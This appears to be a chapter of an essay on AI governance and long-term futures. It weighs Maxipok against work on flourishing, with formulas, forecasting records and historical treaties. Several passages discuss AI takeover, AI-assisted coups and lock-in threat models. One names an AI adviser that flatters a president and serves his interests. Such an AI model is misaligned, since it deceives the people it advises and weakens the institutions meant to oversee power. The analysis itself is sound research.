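Economic theory gives this proposal partial support. The first theorem of welfare economics holds that competitive markets, without problems such as pollution or monopoly, lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But an economy in which one person owns almost everything and eight billion people live in misery could also be Pareto-efficient, since helping them would leave the owner with less. The second theorem holds that, under some further conditions, markets can lead to any Pareto-efficient outcome if a government first redistributes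 wealth in the right way. The redistribution may therefore matter more than the markets, and markets cannot determine how large it should be or whether future generations and digital minds should get a share.

A defender of markets can accept all this and say that the remaining task is to design competition laws and taxes that still work after superintelligence arrives. This task is at least well defined, and success might produce one kind of viatopia. MacAskill's preferred route relies on trade between people with different values. But the proposal would fail if the owners of the most capable AI became powerful enough to change the taxes.

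### Knowing whether society is on track

It is hard to tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future when nobody can describe one. MacAskill's exact definition relies on a highly intelligent and well-informed observer, and no such observer exists. When Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous, MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework for organising people's thinking, and that it still rules out some plans, such as building an AI to maximise happiness and giving it control of the world.

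People can also recognise many societies that are off track without knowing what the best future is. For example, if a ruler can punish every critic and repeal every limit on their own power, nobody can correct the ruler's mistakes. This kind of diagnosis is less useful for questions on which people's values differ, such as whether AI systems should have the vote.

The difficulty is greatest if excellent futures are rare, which is also when viatopia matters most. A society could then have every item on MacAskill's list and still miss the excellent ones. If excellent futures are common, rough signs of progress are enough, but people hardly need a special concept to find one. MacAskill hopes that a minority with good values could get most of what it wants through trade. This is a partial answer because it does not require the whole society to have good values.

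### Who keeps the options open?

Keeping options open requires someone to stop people from closing them. Forethought's list of possible projects includes delaying large-scale space settlement and slowing the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Rules on software would be hard to enforce. Governments could more easily check limits on how many chips or power stations a country builds each year, because other countries can see factories. These limits would still need inspectors, and rivals willing to respond to cheating.

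The American think tank RAND has proposed a national strategy based on the same idea. It recommends that the United States preserve its "Freedom of Action" because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), this would involve tracking the computing power available at home and abroad, developing technology to verify agreements, building up regulatory expertise, overhauling the national security agencies and preparing emergency plans. This would require a very capable state. The strategy also aims to secure an American advantage, so other countries may lose some of the options it preserves for the United States.

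MacAskill acknowledges a similar tension in his own work on an international project to build superintelligence, because such a project could become the concentrated power he fears. He told Wiblin that a coalition of democracies would be safer than an American project, because even five countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian, and each would want to stop the AI from helping with a coup in any of the others. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he presents the coalition mainly as a safer alternative to a project run by one country, and not necessarily as the ideal path.

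Another possible safeguard is to make new institutions temporary. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that each generation can decide for itself. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the organisation. A law on AI could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, in case AI speeds up change so much that 20 years is far too long to wait. But an expiry date works only if somebody can make the institution close, which would be very hard if it controlled the world's most capable AI.

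## Whether survival or the quality of the future matters more

An institution that nobody could close might still be worth having if it prevented human extinction. People who agreed about everything it would do could still disagree about whether to create it, because it would make survival more likely but the future worse. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, implies that they should create it.

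The argument for Maxipok is about scale. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, so it would be about as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Hardly any ordinary project speeds up progress by that much. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

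This calculation compares survival with speed and leaves out quality. A civilisation could last a billion years and be 5 per cent worse throughout than it might have been. That loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, but it is five times as large as the loss from the delay. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that permanent losses like this can matter as much as the risk of catastrophe, and that following Maxipok can therefore do harm.

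### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action, x, with a baseline, b, in which somebody simply wastes the same time or money. They use P for the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K for the expected value of the future if people avoid one. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K. Choosing x instead of b changes it by:

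(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of a catastrophe. The rest is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small groups of terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to nothing. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a future without the government is worth 1, the government has:

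- an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01;
- a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The expected value of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.95, yet Maxipok recommends the government.

The example counts the loss of value forever but the risk of extinction for only one century. Suppose the terrorists would stay equally dangerous for six centuries and nothing else could stop them. Without the government, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 94 per cent, so the government would be the better choice after all. The objection to Maxipok still stands, because the rule would recommend the government even if it made the future 20 per cent worse.

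### Are nearly all futures either excellent or worthless?

Maxipok would be good advice if no action could have much trajectory impact. MacAskill and Assadi's *Dichotomy* assumption would guarantee this. Under Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and no action can put the future in between. The only way to improve the future would then be to make a near-worthless one less likely. Bostrom similarly wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

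One argument for Dichotomy is that survivors will converge on the best future. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls the world could discover what is morally best and not care. Even if moral knowledge always changed people's motives, the dictator could deliberately avoid acquiring it.

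An economic version of the argument relies on wealth instead of wisdom. People usually gain less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but someone who wants to do good may value the millionth good deed as much as the first. Suppose that a person's satisfaction equals the natural logarithm of what they spend on themselves, plus a thousandth of what they spend on moral causes. They will spend the first 1,000 units of their wealth on themselves and everything after that on moral causes. If they own a million units, 99.9 per cent will go to moral causes, even though they care only slightly about them.

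This gives some reason for hope, but some people will always have selfish uses for more resources. They might want to live for as long as physically possible, or to collect star systems. People who each want to be the richest could spend without limit to outdo one another. Those who spend their fortunes on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones, for example by filling space with temples to their god when something else would have done far more good.

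Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, in peace, with hardly any suffering among people, animals or digital beings. MacAskill and Assadi would not swap it for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If such a society is close to the ceiling, many other good societies will be too. On this view, the value of a future is f(W), where W is its total wellbeing and f rises more and more slowly towards a limit.

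The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that the present world is not near it already. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can move only a tiny distance along the curve. Over such a short distance the curve is almost straight, so the value of what humanity adds would grow in proportion to its size, as if there were no ceiling. What people ought to do today would also depend on how happy aliens and ancient societies were, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

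Suffering creates a further problem because it does not seem to have a limit. Civilisation might be heading for a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Somebody could create a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the suffering ten times greater. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only if its chance of ending civilisation is above 90 per cent. (The paper prints this condition the wrong way round.) Bad futures would then range from slightly bad to unimaginably terrible, instead of clustering near zero. Since about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, even a tiny chance of a universe devoted to suffering could outweigh every good possibility. Human survival would then have negative expected value, a conclusion that supporters of Maxipok would want to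 avoid.

The remaining argument is that one use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical good "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for instance, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. Any other future would look almost worthless compared with one full of valorium.

The fact that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless is poor evidence about what people will make. Very few arrangements of metal are cars, yet General Motors makes cars. The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But people's sense of brightness,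 loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the light, sound or weight itself, and there is some sign that pleasure behaves similarly. All of this is weak evidence about minds quite unlike ours, so MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic.

Even if valorium is possible, different groups may divide up the universe. The future's value would then be roughly proportional to the share of star systems controlled by groups that make valorium, so 30 per cent of the systems would give about 30 per cent of the greatest possible value. But if the number of groups were huge, their successes and failures might average out, making most futures turn out alike. Even then, the average would depend on how common good values were when the groups claimed their territory, which people could influence beforehand.

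Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If someone gives some credence to a theory on which futures fall into two groups and some to a theory on which they are spread out, their overall forecast will include many futures in the middle. A defender could answer that the best futures would be far more valuable if Dichotomy were true, so it deserves extra weight. MacAskill and Assadi think it is hard to limit this reasoning to Dichotomy, because somebody can always propose a theory with stakes a hundred times higher. Few people could justify being a hundred times more confident that the new theory is false, so the most extreme theory would end up determining every decision.

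Maxipok could also be right if the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually fade, as most effects of ancient politics have. But dictatorships would fade too, so this argument would justify preventing only the end of civilisation. It would not even justify preventing an AI takeover, because a civilisation of AI systems would still have originated with humans. MacAskill and Assadi also consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. An AI system that enforced a constitution could keep exact copies of itself and check that its goals had not changed. The distances between stars could make territory in space so easy to defend that its first owners keep it. Even a short period of power might lead to lock-in, since a dictator could use 10 years of rule to secure another 20, and AGI might arrive in time to make that rule permanent.

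### Surviving and Flourishing

Showing that people can improve the future without preventing a catastrophe leaves open how much good this would do. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, estimates it with a model that has only two variables. They derive it as follows:

1. Give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1.
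2. The expected value of the future is then the chance of surviving this century times the expected value if we survive, plus the chance of not surviving times the expected value if we don't.
3. Count humanity as not having survived if something has practically guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The second half of the sum is then close to zero and can be dropped.
4. Humanity also has to survive later centuries. Assume that nothing people do now affects their chance of doing so. It then multiplies the value of every option equally, so it makes no difference to which option is best.

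The expected value of the future (EV) is then approximately S × F. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill and Trammell suggest 0.8 for survival (S) and 0.1 for the quality of the future (F), which multiply to give the future a value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to that value (0.01 × 0.1), while raising F by one point adds 0.008 (0.8 × 0.01), eight times as much.

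They prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each shortfall, meaning the distance from S or F to 1:

- The shortfall in S is 0.2. Cutting it by 1 per cent raises S by 0.002 and adds 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002.
- The shortfall in F is 0.9. Cutting it by 1 per cent raises F by 0.009 and adds 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072.

The cut in F's shortfall is worth 36 times as much. The general formula for this ratio is S(1 − F) ÷ [F(1 − S)], which equals S/(1 − S) divided by F/(1 − F). A number divided by its distance from 1 is called its odds, so the ratio is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. Here the odds are 4 and 1/9, and 4 ÷ 1/9 = 36. The larger problem is survival or flourishing, whichever has the lower value.

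| S | F | Value of one percentage point of F, relative to one of S | Value of a 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to one in S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The top row describes someone who is pessimistic about survival but thinks survivors will do very well. For this person, survival is the larger problem by a factor of nine. The other rows use numbers from MacAskill and Trammell, who lean towards the higher ratios and settle on about 100.

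The proportional comparison produces larger ratios partly because it involves a larger change in F than in S. In the middle row, a 1 per cent cut in F's shortfall raises F by 0.9 percentage points, while the same cut for S raises it by only 0.2. The model does not show whether those two changes are equally difficult.

S and F may also be related. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and F is 19 per cent, while in the badly run world the risk is 38 per cent and F is 1 per cent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 38/40, or 95 per cent. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9 per cent of the best feasible future on average, instead of 10 per cent, which makes preventing catastrophes about a fifth as valuable as it would be if S and F were unrelated.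 MacAskill and Trammell admit that the relationship could also run the other way. If computers can do much more with a given amount of processing than anyone now knows, AI could become dangerous faster, but the future it threatened would also be worth more.

### How easily could survivors reach an excellent future?

The case for flourishing depends heavily on a low value of F. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that F is low. A *eutopia* is a future worth at least 90 per cent of the best feasible one. The paper points out that most people in recorded history lived among grave wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often did not recognise them as wrong. People disagree about what is disastrous today, and might name factory farming, abortion, restrictions on immigration or the loss of religious faith, but few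 moral views approve of the world as it is.

Even the common-sense utopia could contain a mistake of this size, even if nobody in it were unhappy about it. Its citizens might own digital beings who deserve freedom. Or they might give those beings the vote and lose everything distinctively human when digital voters became the majority. They might fill the world with blissful machines, which would be a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. They might also waste it by pursuing friendship and knowledge when only pleasure matters. They might settle too little of space, or settle it when they should have left it as a nature reserve.

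MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one very low factor makes the whole value low. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only 0.07. In their simple model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is 1/2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, which is less than 7 per cent of the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile (about 0.48).

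The expected value is low in large part because the factors are assumed to be independent. But a society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also be good at protecting freedom. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.17. That is still low, but raising F from 0.07 to 0.17 would cut the ratio in the previous table by almost two-thirds. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the average future would be worth about half as much as a perfect one.

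MacAskill and Moorhouse also sort moral views into "fussy" ones, on which few futures come close to the best, and "easygoing" ones, on which many do. A view on which value grows in proportion to resources is fussy. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Views that put a ceiling on value can be fussy too. If good and bad things have separate ceilings of equal size, and one solar system's worth of good gets halfway to the ceiling, then one solar system's worth of suffering among 10<sup>22</sup> stars is enough to rule out a mostly great future. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is more easygoing. But when the amounts of good and bad are both enormous, adding a single happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction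 into a eutopia.

These difficulties are real, but ordinary moral intuition favors prioritizing survival. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value so that a future scores below 0.5 only if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. They acknowledge that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. Someone who would refuse to trade the common-sense utopia for that coin toss, and who expects survivors to create something like it, could reasonably put F at 0.8 or 0.9, which would make Maxipok roughly right.

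People who are unsure which moral view is correct can average across several, but the result depends on how they put the views on a common scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who divides their confidence equally among three views that value the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53 if all three views attach the same importance to the difference between extinction and the best feasible future, but other scales are at least as plausible. The choice of scale can reverse a decision. One method strongly favours a safe plan with a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia over a plan with a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia, while another method favours the second plan. F is therefore partly a moral judgement, and better forecasting alone cannot determine it.

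### Neglected problems and difficult ones

A large problem is not always the best one to work on. MacAskill and Trammell also consider how neglected each problem is, since the first person to work on something usually achieves more than the thousandth, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress a given increase in effort would bring.

They estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. People do not want to die, so governments have a strong reason to spend more on survival as the dangers become clearer. When American officials assess safety measures, they assume that people would pay about $10 million per death prevented. At that rate, Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone feels a similar need to make sure that people use distant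 star systems well.

If flourishing has 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, it would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable for an extra dollar to do equal good in both areas. MacAskill and Trammell think it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Its greater neglectedness and lower tractability would then roughly cancel out, leaving its advantage in scale. MacAskill and Trammell nevertheless conclude only that flourishing is in at least "the same ballpark" as survival.

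Their caution is justified. If S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, the scale of flourishing is only 1.9 times that of survival. If flourishing were also 10 times more neglected but 100 times less tractable, work on survival would do about five times as much good. These estimates are not independent, because the lack of public interest that makes flourishing neglected also makes progress harder. Some people may resist, such as owners of AI systems, who would have a financial reason to oppose rights for those systems. Rules for space need governments to agree, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Work on flourishing may also come too early or too late to make a difference.

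MacAskill and Trammell reply first with a calculation. If each doubling of effort solves 10 per cent of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to make the same progress. They think few solvable problems are much harder than that. They also cite the history of work on AI takeover. A decade earlier it had seemed hopelessly speculative, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and they had been very sceptical of it themselves. Research and new organisations changed that. The precedent is encouraging, though people tend to remember the speculative fields that succeeded.

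### What if later centuries are dangerous too?

The S × F model assumes that people today cannot change humanity's chance of surviving later centuries. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much the expected value of the future depends on that chance. In the paper's simplest model, every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999.

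Suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk are each worth half the value of a century. In this model, preventing extinction is no more valuable when extinction is more likely, although people who believe that it is likely usually think otherwise. The gain can be astronomical only if the danger is temporary, and Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this.

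This objection applies just as much to work on flourishing. If humanity will probably die out within a few centuries anyway, a better future will not last long either. The ratio of 36 stays the same, but both kinds of work become less valuable relative to helping people alive today.

The model also leaves out the value of institutions that would make every later century safer. They don't raise F, which assumes that humanity survives, and they raise S only through their effect on this century. If the risk were 20 per cent per century, cutting it by 90 per cent in *every* century would be worth 45 centuries, while eliminating only this century's risk would be worth one. *High risk, low reward* questions whether an institution founded now could last long enough. The AI-enforced constitution that MacAskill and Assadi worry about might make that possible.

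### Replies in defence of Maxipok

The case against Maxipok may refute a stronger claim than Bostrom made. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok is a heuristic. A heuristic can give the wrong answer in some cases, such as the world government, and still be worth following if it does better overall than the alternatives. On this view, MacAskill and Assadi needed to show that their alternative works better in practice, and they did not directly argue for this. They recommend avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any that occurs, which requires people to judge which permanent arrangements are better. Maxipok requires less judgement and may be easier for rivals to agree on.

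Cotton-Barratt also defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. Most things that could become locked in with predictable, harmful effects might leave the future with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not.

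The results of the S × F model depend heavily on where people draw the line between survival and catastrophe. Suppose that S is 0.8, and that half of the surviving futures are worth 5 per cent of the best feasible future and half are worth 15 per cent. F is then 0.1, and reducing its shortfall by a given proportion is worth 36 times as much as reducing the shortfall in S by the same proportion. If any future worth less than 10 per cent counts as a catastrophe, S falls to 0.4, F rises to 0.15 and the ratio drops to about 4, even though the possible futures and their probabilities are the same. Some of the disagreement about survival and flourishing is therefore about whether to call a very disappointing future a catastrophe.

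Futures worse than nothing complicate both positions. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, because otherwise raising S would do harm. An average of 0.1 could come from a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −0.8. Replacing the terrible future with an empty one would raise F to 0.18 without improving the good future. If the terrible future became more than twice as likely, F would be negative, and preventing extinction would make things worse on average.

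Preventing terrible futures counts as work on flourishing in this model, but it looks much more like the diagnostic approach than the constructive one. The argument for flourishing is about which goal matters more, and people can pursue either goal through analysis or design. For example, a study of how someone might use AI to seize power could raise F, and MacAskill and Trammell mention AI-enabled military coups as a neglected problem of this kind. They also think the most important work on flourishing for now is founding organisations and doing basic research, because nobody yet knows which strategies are most promising.

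## Whether institutions can be designed in advance

Waiting to design institutions is appealing when nobody knows which strategies are most promising. An institution designed today would have to govern AI systems that do not exist yet, and people who design it later will know much more about those systems. This doubt about designing in advance applies equally to treaties against catastrophe and plans for a good future.

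### The case for waiting

AI may develop in ways nobody expects, so a plan made now could address a problem that never arises, or rely on an organisation that has lost its influence by the time the plan is needed. Designers who wait could also have much better AI advisers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this argument. If AI will soon make it much quicker to find new drugs, researchers who search for them by hand today can help only the patients who fall ill before then. The paper also argues that preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, has limited value because both are likely to arrive late. It still suggests that a few people develop expertise in them.

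AI advisers are improving quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. But people who design institutions mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how much less likely a war would be if two countries signed a particular treaty. Alexander lists such questions among the remaining challenges. They are also hard to score, because countries will never sign most of the treaties people ask about. An AI system could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still give poor advice about constitutions.

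### The Collingridge dilemma and closing windows

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with waiting, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on motor cars thought the most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had already built cities around cars by the time they understood what cars would do to cities and the climate.

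Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which resembles Popper's piecemeal engineering. To illustrate why this matters, suppose that an institution designed today has a 20 per cent chance of suiting the world that arrives. One designed in five years would have a 60 per cent chance, but there is only a 25 per cent chance that powerful countries will still accept a new institution by then.

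- **Waiting** gives a 15 per cent chance of a suitable institution (0.25 × 0.6).
- **Designing now and never changing it** gives 20 per cent.
- **Designing now and replacing it later if possible** gives 30 per cent (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2).

Replacement works best here only because the example assumes that the first institution does no harm and does not obstruct the second. If the first institution's officials fought to keep it, replacement could lose its advantage.

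The argument for acting early also assumes that some opportunities to act will disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons to expect this. First, a danger may arrive before the AI that could help with it. A politician or executive might use AI of only moderate ability to seize a country, and any superintelligence built there afterwards would obey that person. Second, early rules set precedents. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones they build later.

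Another reason to start early is that human institutions move slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for years, so whoever is in charge when AI begins to improve very rapidly will probably stay in charge throughout, and will rely on what they have already learned. Finally, the chance to agree on sharing power can disappear within a country as well as between rival ones. Nearly all Americans might support a rule today that stops any small group from taking over the government, but those who later see a chance to take over would resist it.

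The reasons for acting early are not equally strong. Negotiations over many treaties have been delayed, but the claim about precedents also counts against acting early, since a bad rule can last as long as a good one. The paper's most cautious suggestion is for countries to agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, or at least not without wide approval. This would avoid the difficulty by postponing the decision, so that people could make it with better advice.

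Even people who intend to leave decisions to AI advisers have work to do beforehand. Civil servants in sensitive posts often cannot use the best models, and changing procurement and privacy rules takes time. Developers also have to decide what kind of advice the systems will give. A system that flatters a president and helps them pursue their own interests would design institutions poorly, however intelligent it was. Somebody also has to decide in advance how a system should handle instructions that may conflict. The paper asks what an AI system told to obey both the president and the American constitution should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional.

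### Whether an ideal can guide action

Disappearing opportunities to shape AI governance are a reason to act, but not necessarily to describe ideal institutions. A description of a good future might inspire people without telling them what to do. In that case, a handful would be enough, and everyone else could work on practical policy.

Rory Gillis, who has defended AI ideal governance against several objections, replies that a positive goal can set a general direction for others to turn into specific measures. Such a goal can also help with fairly immediate choices. Gillis cites a 2021 World Economic Forum report on six possible economic futures. If people want AI to take over dull tasks and leave them with fulfilling jobs, developers should concentrate on systems that work alongside humans, whereas a universal basic income becomes more important if people would rather not work at all.

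Gillis accepts that the uncertain path of AI makes positive goals hard to set, but responds that people can choose goals they could reach by several routes, so that no single technical prediction matters too much. Gillis adds that people can learn from plans they never carry out. For example, someone who works out why a life without jobs appeals to them may find ways to share leisure more equally, even if AI is never able to do every job.

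This is a good defence of choosing a direction, but it is less convincing for designing institutions, because their details often depend on facts that nobody has yet. A government that wants to preserve fulfilling jobs still has to decide which training to pay for, so it needs to know which of those jobs AI will soon do better than people.

### How recent forecasts have fared

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress. The groups included superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Most people expected too little, as these examples show:

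| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics** | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
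| **AI solves a major open problem in mathematics** | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Events that these leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

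Todd attributes the errors partly to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the relevant scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one very quickly.

Both sides of the argument about waiting can cite this record. The errors were large enough to ruin a detailed timetable. But most of them placed breakthroughs too late, and anyone who put off designing institutions because a breakthrough seemed 30 years away would have had almost none of those years left to prepare.

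One response is to tie measures to triggers instead of dates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people agree beforehand on a sign that very rapid progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. These measures can work whether the trigger comes in two years or twenty, provided people can tell when it has come.

Forecasts of politics have done worse than forecasts of technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Cleo Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and widespread AI assistants by 2026. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political opinions, and an internet divided between ideological camps, but none of these happened to the extent he feared. *AI 2027*, which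 he and his colleagues published in 2025, predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Most of those failures were predictions of harm, so the objection to early design applies to early diagnosis too. The steps in many threat models are political. The coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe depend on whether governments let AI replace soldiers and officials. The gradual loss of human influence depends on how states behave when they no longer need workers. Nardo points out that nobody can answer questions like these by extrapolating a trend.

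A threat model can be useful even if its forecast is wrong, because it needs only to identify a route to disaster that somebody might take. A cheap safeguard against that route may be worth having even if nobody takes it, just as fire doors are worth installing although most buildings never burn down. Some institutional designs, such as tools for verifying agreements, can also be useful when forecasts are wrong. Uncertainty most weakens plans and threat models that require events to happen in a particular order.

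### Three designs from the twentieth century

The people who designed institutions for atomic energy, the post-war economy and outer space could not predict the future any better than we can, and their results were very different.

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling it, but the two leaders decided to keep the project secret. A detailed American design came only in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, when a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a report by a group of advisers under David Lilienthal. The advisers doubted that inspectors could reliably police plants in national hands, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. If the authority alone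 could operate such plants, the discovery of any other plant would be a clear warning, without anyone having to prove what its owners intended.

Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The authority never came into being. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but lets countries own them.

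The Bretton Woods conference was more successful. John Maynard Keynes in Britain and Harry Dexter White in the United States were drafting plans for the post-war economy by early 1942, when nobody knew who would win the war. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and what is now the World Bank. They worked from a diagnosis, since many of them blamed the economic disasters of the 1930s partly on competitive devaluations and trade barriers.

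Governments adopted only part of what the planners wanted. Keynes had proposed a new international currency and pressure on countries with large trade surpluses as well as those with deficits. The United States expected to have a surplus and to provide much of the money, and the final agreement was closer to White's plan. The system took much longer to work than its designers had hoped. Britain made the pound freely convertible into dollars in 1947, as a condition of an American loan, and had to stop after about five weeks. The fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, but the Fund and the Bank took on other work and still exist. A planned International Trade Organization was never created because the American Congress would not approve it, and a provisional trade agreement from 1947 served in its place for almost half a century.

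The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967, less than two years before the first Moon landing. It forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or to claim the Moon and other celestial bodies as territory. These rules have lasted, which supports the argument that early precedents matter. But the treaty does not clearly settle who may own minerals a company extracts in space. A 1979 agreement called for an international system to manage them, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed out. American law has recognised private ownership of such minerals since 2015.

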